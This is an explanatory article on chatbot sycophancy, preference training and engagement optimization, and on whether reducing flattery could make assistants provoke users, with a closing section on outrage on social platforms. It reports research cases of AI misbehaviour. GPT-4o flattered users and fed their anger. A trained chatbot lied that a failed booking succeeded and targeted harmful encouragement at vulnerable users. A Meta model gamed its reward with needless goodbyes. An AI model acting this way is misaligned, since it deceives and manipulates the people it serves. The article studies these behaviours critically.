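# Would Training Chatbots to Disagree Instead of Flatter Make Them Provoke Users for Engagement?

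## What does it mean for a chatbot to flatter, disagree or provoke?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write by predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models to give replies that people rate highly, which is called preference training. A common side effect is sycophancy, in which the chatbot agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the facts or merits support. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it four days later, admitting that it was "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Developers now train their chatbots to disagree more.

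That correction may carry its own risk. Arguments can hold attention too, so an assistant that needles its users might keep them typing just as a flattering one does. Judging the risk requires distinguishing disagreement from antagonism. Disagreement means saying that a user's claim, plan or judgment is wrong or doubtful, while antagonism means being hostile, mocking, condescending or needling towards the user.

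### One business plan, four replies

Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a coffee cart and asks what the assistant thinks. She expects to sell 40 cups a day at $4 each. Ingredients cost $1.50 a cup, and rent for the pitch is $110 a day. The plan loses $10 a day even if she pays herself nothing, because 40 cups leave only $100 after ingredients.

| Reply | What the assistant writes | Is it right? | Manner |
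|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "What a brilliant plan! You clearly have a gift for business. I'd start tomorrow." | No, the cart loses money | Complimentary |
| Politely critical | "At 40 cups you'd be about $10 a day short after rent. You'd break even at 44, so it may be worth looking for a cheaper pitch." | Yes | Courteous |
| Rudely critical | "Did you even do the sums? You'd lose $10 a day. A child with a lemonade stand would have noticed." | Yes | Mocking |
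| Rude but wrong | "You can't even set a price. At $4 you lose money on every cup you pour, genius." | No, each cup brings in $2.50 | Mocking |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a real example of flattery from a Reddit post. A user said they had pitched ChatGPT a gag business selling excrement on a stick, and that it called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000.

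The rude but wrong reply is pessimistic about the cart, and the plan does fail, but not for the reason the reply gives. It criticizes the pricing, which the user got right, and misses the problem with the rent. Accuracy is therefore a property of each claim in a reply, and a critical tone doesn't make any of them more accurate.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) lay out this accuracy scale as a grid in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. An assistant can agree with a correct claim (genuine agreement), agree with a false one (sycophantic agreement), or disagree, correctly or incorrectly. If the user had expected 60 cups a day, the cart would clear $40 after rent, and "yes, this works" would be genuine agreement. They count agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, because otherwise it might simply lack the knowledge.

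Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, distinguish a chatbot's stance (what it says) from its demeanor (how it says it). They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, which either drifted towards the user's opinion or stayed balanced, and was either complimentary or neutral. Drifting towards the user's opinion reduced perceived authenticity and trust when the chatbot was complimentary, but raised both when it was neutral. Stance and demeanor can therefore be varied separately, but their effects interact, and agreement may mislead people more easily when it comes without compliments.

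Sun and Wang deliberately left out a hostile version. They regarded hostility as a distinct phenomenon and noted that developers train commercial chatbots to avoid it. Their demeanor scale therefore stops at neutral and does not cover antagonism.

A chatbot can therefore become less sycophantic without becoming more hostile. The polite reply corrects the flattering one's verdict and drops its compliments, and neither change requires an insult. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, quoted by Georgetown Law, aim for the polite reply, instructing the assistant to "politely push back" and to act as "a firm sounding board" when users ask for criticism. However, *Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024), which argues that deliberately difficult machines could benefit some users, puts "disagreeable" and "rude" into a single definition. Under that definition, the polite and rude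 critics of the coffee cart would differ only in degree.

There is some evidence from inside the models that the components of sycophancy are separate. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes this distinction in behaviour, noting that a model can agree without praising, praise without agreeing, or do both. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested it inside a model. They recorded the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes as it produces each word, for replies that showed a behaviour and for replies that did not. They then subtracted the average for the second group from the average for the first, which gave a direction for that behaviour. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it was writing made the behaviour more frequent.

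When researchers pushed the open model Qwen3-30B along its internal direction for sycophantic agreement, it endorsed more false claims, but its rate of praise barely changed. Pushing it along the praise direction increased compliments and barely affected agreement. Two smaller models behaved similarly. A developer who trains out false agreement may therefore leave the compliments in place. However, the experiments relied mainly on arithmetic and simple facts, and none involved hostility, so it is only a reasonable guess that disagreement and antagonism separate as cleanly inside a model.

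### Measuring flattery when there is no right answer

Arithmetic can help check an answer about the coffee cart, but not one about whether to confront a sister over an old quarrel, and people bring chatbots many questions of the second kind. Counting false agreements also doesn't show whether people would perceive a reply as fawning. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and complained that researchers were not testing human perception at all.

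Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, supply a questionnaire for this purpose. Raters read a conversation and mark how far they agree with eight statements about the chatbot, from 1 to 5. The statements fall into three facets:

- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree with the user's points and did not question the user's assumptions.
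- **Obsequiousness:** it showed excessive flattery, appeared eager to please and put getting into the user's good graces first.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and appeared excited to engage with the user.

The researchers started with 30 candidate statements from dictionaries and earlier papers and cut them to eight over three studies with 877 raters in total. In the first study, the statements about disagreement were useless because the chatbots hardly ever disagreed, so the later studies used chatbots instructed either to flatter or to challenge. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 on the whole scale and the challenging ones 2.70. With new raters and conversations, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. Answers to the eight statements were consistent with one another, and a model with three facets fitted them clearly better than one with a single trait, although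 one index of fit fell slightly outside the usual limit. Three language models that rated 838 conversations also distinguished the two kinds of chatbot.

One limitation is that the human raters were judging other people's conversations. Someone on the receiving end of flattery may not notice it.

Two results bear on provocation. The challenging chatbots still scored 3.51 and 3.61 on excitement, above the midpoint of 3, so a chatbot can push back and still seem glad to be talking. Raters also expressed a greater intention to use chatbots that seemed more excited and a lower intention to use those that seemed more obsequious, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to intention. These correlations are modest and the question was hypothetical, but they don't support the idea that a chatbot must be obsequious to be appealing.

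The scale has no statements about hostility. Disagreement lowers the score for uncritical agreement whether or not it is correct, so all three critics would score low: the two who were right about the coffee cart and the one who was rude and wrong. A company that tracked only this score could see it fall without learning that its assistant had become hostile. It would need separate measures of accuracy and antagonism.

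### What counts as engagement

Engagement means how much people use a product, which can be measured in several ways. On social platforms, the word usually covers actions such as clicks, likes and comments, along with time spent watching or reading. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines it that way and reports retention, whether people keep coming back, as a separate outcome. For chatbots, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) uses conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. It measures retention as the share of users who are active on a given day, typically the thirtieth, after their first conversation.

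These measures can move in opposite directions. In a well-known case, a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing gave some users very poor results, and queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that people who cannot find what they want search again, and that advertisements look better beside bad results. Total queries in a month are the number of users, times sessions per user, times queries per session. Poor results raise queries per session immediately, but dissatisfied people later open fewer sessions or go to a competitor.

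A similar pattern appeared in logs from Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019 mainly to entertain people. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, examined 2,000 users. Those with the most sessions had shorter ones on average, and those with the longest sessions had fewer. Zo's poor memory may be part of the reason, since people who had confided in it found that it remembered nothing a day later. The data are correlational, so they can't establish whether long conversations discouraged people from returning.

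The trade-off also doesn't always hold. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that on a content platform, longer sessions were associated with faster return visits at every cut-off tested, from 2 to 38 minutes. That result is also observational.

In the coffee cart example, the polite reply might end the conversation after one message, because the user has her answer, and bring her back a week later with new figures. The rude but wrong reply might draw three indignant messages about the price of milk and then lose her for good. The rude reply would therefore score higher on messages but lower on return visits. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, adding that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also says the company does track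 whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

### When provocation becomes a trap

Provocation is antagonism or needless contradiction that draws a further reply. An engagement trap is a pattern in which a system earns reward for use that the user would not endorse on reflection. For provocation to produce such a trap, three conditions must all hold:

1. Provocation raises some measure of use.
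2. Users would not endorse that use on reflection, or it harms them.
3. Training or product decisions reward it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

It is hard to establish whether provocation raises use. By definition a provocation gets one more reply, but the user may then leave sooner or come back less often. A proper test would compare it with a courteous reply that makes the same point, using a measure chosen in advance. Antagonism can also cut a conversation short. In a single anecdote, one of the researchers behind *Antagonistic AI* typed in a personal difficulty, got a flippant answer, roughly that there were better things to do, and put the phone down. GPT-4's standard reply, an apology with a list of suggestions, led to more use, but that use was of doubtful value because it relieved no distress.

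*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates why users might not endorse the extra use. A party guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. In the paper's mathematical model of online media, a user's impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and the reflective self decides only when the item has no such appeal. Sessions can lengthen because the content is worth more to the reflective self or because the impulsive self decides more often, and session length alone does not reveal which. In the model, use can also climb steadily until people suddenly quit altogether.

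A heated exchange with a chatbot could be something a user finds hard to stop but later regrets, or something they value. Some people like to argue, and Brinkman and Grudin list friendly adversarial debates among the popular uses of the chatbot Zo. A user who enjoys the argument and is still glad of it the next day has not been trapped, even if the exchange was long.

The remaining condition depends on how preference training works. People compare or rate a model's replies, and developers use those judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how well people will like a new reply. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Whatever tends to raise the score becomes more common, including habits nobody asked for. The judgments can come from paid raters or from ordinary users. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks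 as a reward, and it later said this weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Companies can also reward use directly. Irvine and colleagues, working at the chatbot company Chai Research, trained a reward model on what users did after each reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all, whether angry or delighted. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, this approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. A reward that could favor provocation therefore already exists. The gains do not show that the selected replies were antagonistic, and the higher retention suggests that many users liked them.

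The Bing bug is the reverse case. People searched more when the results got worse, and it is hard to imagine anyone endorsing the extra searches. But the Bing team advised against judging success by query counts and recommended sessions per user as the main measure to increase, so the bad results were not rewarded.

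## Why does training reward flattery, and could it reward provocation?

Preference training changes how often a model writes each of the replies it could already write. Whether this produces flattery, candor or provocation depends on what the starting model tends to write and on what the reward measures. A standard formula shows how the two combine.

### How a reward changes the mix of replies

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how the gap between a reward model's scores for two replies predicts how often people choose one over the other. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people choose the first reply is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

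When developers then adjust the chatbot, they aim for the highest average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that people judged. Without it, the chatbot could also collapse into a handful of high-scoring answers. The ideal solution to this problem is:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

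- **x** is the prompt, including the conversation so far, and **y** is one possible reply.
- **π₀(y | x)** is the probability that the starting model writes that reply.
- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the trained model writes it.
- **r(x, y)** is the reward for the reply.
- **β** is a positive number that sets the strength of the drift penalty. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets the reward dominate.
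- **Z(x)** is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

So a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Real training only approximates this, because models and data are finite. Under the formula, only differences in reward matter, since adding a point to every reply's reward changes nothing. A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, but a rare one can become common if its reward is high enough.

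### Three replies to the coffee cart

Suppose the user with the coffee cart could get a flattering reply, a candid and courteous one, or a provoking one. The starting model writes these 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, and β is 0.25. All the numbers in this example are invented.

If the reward comes from user ratings, the flattering, candid and provoking replies might get 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. The flattering reply's old probability of 0.3 is multiplied by exp(1.0/0.25), or 54.6, which makes 16.4. The same calculation gives 9.9 for the candid reply and 0.15 for the provoking one. Dividing each by their total gives new probabilities of about 62%, 37% and 1%. Users in this example like the candid reply quite well, but its probability falls because they like the flattering one better.

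Another possible reward counts the messages the user sends afterwards. The flattering reply gets 0.5, the candid one 0.3 because it settles the question, and the provoking one 1.0 because the user argues back. Suppose the developer then subtracts 0.5 from the flattering reply's reward to try to suppress flattery. The table also includes a reward that averages ratings and message counts.

| Reward (invented numbers) | Flattering | Candid | Provoking |
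|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Ratings | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| Ratings, with flattery penalized | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| Message count | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Message count, with flattery penalized | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| Average of the two | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Average of the two, with flattery penalized | 13% | 72% | 15% |

The same penalty on flattery makes the assistant mostly candid when the rest of the reward comes from ratings and mostly provoking when it comes from message counts. The penalty shifts probability from flattery to the other replies in proportion to the shares they already had. Under ratings, the candid reply is 66 times as common as the provoking one, so it gains almost all of that probability. Under message counts, the provoking reply is 2.7 times as common as the candid one, so it gains most of it.

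A developer is more likely to mix several rewards than to use message counts alone. With an even mix, penalizing flattery nearly doubles provocation, from 8% to 15%, but candid replies replace most of the lost flattery. Message counts would have to make up about 81% of the mix before provoking replies outnumbered candid ones. Different starting figures would change that threshold. The example also assumes that provocation draws more messages than any other kind of reply, which would need to be tested with data.

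### When training amplifies a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this reasoning into general theorems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training described above. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value in their paper means a stronger pull from the reward.)

Their first theorem covers any behaviour that can be measured in a reply. The change in that behaviour equals its covariance with the weight exp(reward/β) across the starting model's replies, divided by Z. A behaviour that is either present or absent becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average weight than the replies that don't. In the ratings example, the flattering reply has a weight of 54.6 and the other two average 14.3, so flattery becomes more common. Agreement with false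 claims likewise becomes more common when it is overrepresented among high-reward replies.

The exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring replies. Agreeing replies could score worse than corrections on average and still become more common, if a few of them scored extremely well and the drift penalty was weak. When the penalty is strong, the second theorem gives a simpler test, which is whether agreement earns a higher average reward than correction. If the starting model almost never endorses a false claim, training has little to amplify.

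The third theorem applies to systems that generate several replies and send the one with the highest score, as Chai Research's chatbot did. In these systems, a behaviour becomes more frequent if it is especially common among the top-ranked replies, and generating more candidates strengthens the effect.

These theorems take the reward as given. To explain where a bias towards agreement comes from, Shapira and colleagues compare pairs of replies, one endorsing a user's false belief and the other correcting it. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses the endorsement, then average this over all pairs. If the reward model represents the raters' preferences exactly, a positive average means that agreement earns more reward than correction, and a negative average means the opposite. If the reward model is imperfect, agreement still earns more when the average is positive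 and large enough compared with the model's errors.

The average can be negative even if endorsements win most comparisons. An endorsement that wins 55% of the votes contributes only 0.2, while one that wins 1% contributes −4.6, which outweighs 22 of the narrow wins. Raters who often mildly prefer agreement could therefore still keep the reward from favoring false endorsements on average, if they occasionally reject one by a wide margin.

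The researchers measured how common the bias is using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Endorsement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correction did on the rest. When the researchers sampled replies and kept the best-scoring one, larger samples produced more sycophancy on the first group of prompts and less on the second. Preference training can thus increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompt.

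The first three theorems apply to antagonism as well as sycophancy. The condition for training to produce more hostile replies is that such replies are overrepresented among those that earn a high reward. That seems unlikely when the reward comes from people who dislike being insulted, but more plausible when it counts users' replies regardless of tone. The experiments measured only agreement, so they provide no estimate for hostility under either kind of reward.

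Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users are a particularly risky source of reward, because those users are judging replies to their own questions.

### What happened with GPT-4o

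OpenAI added such clicks to its rewards in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed what followed on the company's focus on short-term feedback, which did not take into account how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that their combined effect, and not the user ratings alone, had weakened its main reward signal. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since they sometimes favor agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had worsened it in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining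 the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much of the problem they caused.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a randomized comparison with the old version, seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but their hands-on checks did not explicitly look for sycophancy, and none of the launch evaluations tracked it. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B result should have been weak reassurance, because a model trained partly on users' approval will tend to do well on a test of whether they approve.

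The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural problems block a release and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

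OpenAI said the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A chatbot can feed someone's anger by taking their side, so a heated conversation may be a sign of sycophancy rather than antagonism towards the user.

### Experiments with simulated audiences

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned about training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot was almost entirely well behaved at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

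The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change. An average over all users can therefore hide behavior that only a few of them see, which could include provoking people who enjoy or can't resist an argument.

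In another setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users gave bad ratings when they were told about the error, so the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the pleasing lie, this needless pushback avoided the bad rating. The pushback was polite and did not serve to prolong the conversation, so it was not provocation. But it shows that filtering out one behaviour can lead a model to earn the same reward in another way, which can include disagreeing with users.

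In a later experiment on competition for an audience, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose the message they preferred from each pair. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages, and in one version also trained them to predict the audience's reasons.

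Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its starting version, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the changes were small, such as a rise in populist rhetoric from 26.7% to 30.0% of one model's election messages. In one example, a vague line about defending the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". The largest percentage increase was in disinformation in social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. The same training reduced disinformation in the other model's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%.

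El and Zou define social media engagement as the rate at which a post beats a rival in a simulated comparison, which doesn't capture messages, time spent or return visits. They confirmed with human participants that training improved one model's sales pitches, which won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but did not run such a test for political messages or social media posts. The hostility in the election messages was directed at a third party, and a candidate who attacks opponents in front of supporters is closer to a flatterer than to a chatbot that insults its user.

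In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a model trained on highly liked public comments reached a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for one trained on randomly chosen comments. But contrarian content did not automatically do better, since a model trained to deny climate change scored 1.91 and one trained to accept it scored 3.23. All these scores are predictions of how an audience would respond.

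### Experiments with real users

Companies have also trained chatbots on the behaviour of real users, and the results vary with the behaviour they reward. In a 30-day test on the Chai app, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models for choosing replies. The first predicted whether the user would write back, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a replacement, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

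| Rewarded behaviour | Messages per conversation | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not asking for a replacement | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation alone gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. One possible explanation is that some of the extra messages came from confused or irritated users, but the researchers did not measure tone. The result still suggests that a company that wants people to come back has a commercial reason not to reward every further message equally.

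Rewarding affection had a different effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can give a reply. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose this signal because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, although this is only a correlation. They gave predicted Love reactions a moderate weight in one version and a heavier weight in another, then compared both with a baseline in a live test.

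The heavily weighted version received 28% more Love reactions, and the moderate one 9.7% more. Both became more cheerful, but they scored 16% and 4% lower, respectively, on a separate measure of helpfulness and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The heavily weighted version also said goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every turn, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model had learned to do this because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

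This is nearly the opposite of provocation. The assistant became sweeter and tried to close the conversation because it was rewarded for approval, not for further messages. Han and colleagues describe the goodbyes as reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A reward for continued conversation could encourage a different hack. Needling is one possibility, along with cliffhangers, personal questions and unfinished answers.

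The largest published example of training a chatbot to increase use is a Meta system for social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models, optimized "directly for product engagement metrics". It measures breadth, the average share of periods in which a person used the characters at all, and depth, the average amount of activity among those who did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and, in a different version, 19.4% in depth.

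The main reward in this system came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. The developers also built models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a person would continue the conversation within 10 minutes. They used these predictions to help select replies for training, but decided that the predictions were too easy to exploit as a direct reward. For instance, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so a model trained on those clicks would learn to flatter. Nie and colleagues link this to the GPT-4o problem.

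In one release, training pushed too hard, and a high predicted reward was no longer a sign that people would use the product more. The reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but when users tried the new version, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The developers afterwards aimed to keep that share below 65%.

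Over the 15 versions, the share of the characters' replies with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a moralizing tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. This goes against the idea that training for engagement must produce antagonism. However, the developers monitored both qualities and corrected problems along the way, so the trend doesn't show what the engagement reward would have done alone. None of their twelve published measures of reply style and quality covers hostility towards the user. The characters were also made for entertainment, and people may use them very differently from an assistant that checks a business plan.

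### What companies have disclosed

There is direct evidence that at least two companies, Chai Research and Meta, have used predictions of continued conversation to shape social chatbots. The evidence for general assistants is weaker. The Love experiment involved Meta's general assistant, but its reward was a reaction to a reply, not a count of messages or minutes. The paper reports a live test but does not show that Meta kept either retrained version.

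OpenAI says that when it chooses rewards for training ChatGPT, it considers factors including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them. Neither of its accounts of the GPT-4o episode names messages sent, minutes spent or return visits as a training reward, but neither gives a complete list of rewards or their weights, so they don't rule out such measures. These documents don't describe how Anthropic, Google or xAI train their assistants.

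Usage can influence an assistant even if it is never part of the training reward. OpenAI looks at "usage patterns" alongside ratings and side-by-side preferences in the A/B tests it runs before a launch. Suppose a company trained several versions of an assistant and always released the one people used most. If that version happened to be slightly more argumentative, the company would have selected for provocation without training for it. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives usage patterns in its launch decisions.

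## How do outrage and argument raise engagement on social platforms?

Social media companies have been optimizing for engagement far longer than chatbot companies have, and researchers have tested how this affects the posts people see. Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) sell advertising, so they gain when people stay longer and click more. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes the resulting worry that rude or hostile posts may draw more engagement than pleasant ones, even though people dislike them. Much of the research concerns outrage, meaning anger at someone who seems to have done wrong.

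### How a ranking system turns reactions into reach

The simplest feed is chronological and shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Large platforms mostly rank posts by how likely the user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including whether the user would retweet a post (share it with their own followers), reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In outline, such a system works like this:

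1. The platform gathers posts it could show, often including some from accounts the user doesn't follow.
2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that the user will react to each post in each way.
3. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight, the number of points it gives that reaction, and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, where more people see them and react.
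5. Those reactions become data for the next predictions.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a comment 15. The table compares two posts, using invented numbers throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her new coffee cart | 20% | 3% | 1% | 0.50 |
| An attack on a rival party's tax plans | 5% | 10% | 4% | 1.15 |

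If only likes counted, the photo would score 0.20 and the attack 0.05. The weights on emoji reactions and comments put the attack ahead. If every emoji reaction to the attack were an angry face and the platform gave angry faces no points, the attack's score would fall to 0.65. That would still be higher than the photo's score, because people also argue in the comments, and a comment earns the same points whatever its tone. Chai's reward for any further message likewise did not depend on the message's tone.

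Facebook announced in 2018 that its ranking would give more value to "deeper" engagement such as reactions and comments. According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post in 2021, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts mentioning political opponents were especially likely to attract comments and angry reactions. The 2018 change may therefore have pushed such posts up the feed, but the researchers couldn't test this because Facebook discloses too little about its ranking.

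Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts that several hundred users would have seen in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 722 comments on average, compared with 145 in the chronological feed, and about four to five times as many likes and reposts. A system that ranks posts by predicted reactions should produce this difference, but the counts don't show whether the comments were hostile.

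Ranking may also change what people write, because posts shown to more people get more likes. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that posting behavior in four large online datasets followed the pattern of reward learning, in which people repeat whatever has recently been rewarded. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to outrage in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Receiving likes and shares for outrage led people to express more of it later, and the effect was strongest among users with politically moderate networks, according to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. This resembles preference training, except that the audience's approval trains a person instead of a model.

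### Which posts people share

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral words, emotional words and moral-emotional words such as "hate", which appear in both the moral and emotional dictionaries they used. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change, an average of about 20%. These increases multiply, so a tweet with three such words would be expected to get about 73% more retweets than a similar tweet with none. The increases are from a low base, since only 23–30% of the tweets were retweeted at all.

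Moral-emotional language can be positive as well as angry, and which kind was shared more depended on the topic. For climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive words made no clear difference. For same-sex marriage, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer, at a time when most tweets on the subject were celebratory. Anger was also associated with more sharing for climate change and less for same-sex marriage. Sadness was associated with less sharing for all three topics.

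Milli and colleagues note that later attempts to replicate the moral-emotional effect had mixed results. The emotional tone that spreads best also depends on the subject. In *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, each positive word in a tweet about a research article was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no detectable effect. The studies of politics therefore don't establish that hostility spreads in general.

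There is stronger evidence that hostility between groups raises engagement. Rathje and colleagues examined 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that named the poster's political side or the opposing one, such as "liberal", "Republican" or the names of politicians, along with several kinds of emotional language. The table shows how each additional word of a given type changed the odds that someone shared a post, averaged over eight datasets.

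| Each additional word that... | Change in sharing |
|---|---|
| names the opposing side | +67% |
| expresses negative emotion | +14% |
| is moral-emotional | +10% |
| names the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| expresses positive emotion | −5% |

The effect of naming opponents on engagement was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. It did not differ detectably between liberals and conservatives or between Facebook and Twitter.

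The emoji reactions suggest that animosity was part of the appeal of posts about opponents. Each additional word about opponents roughly doubled the number of angry reactions. It also went with more "haha" reactions, which may have been mockery. Words about the author's own side mainly drew "love". But a post can name an opponent without insulting them. One of the most shared posts in the data simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, which many people would have passed on as news.

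*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity became much more predictive right after a group's own leadership came under pressure.

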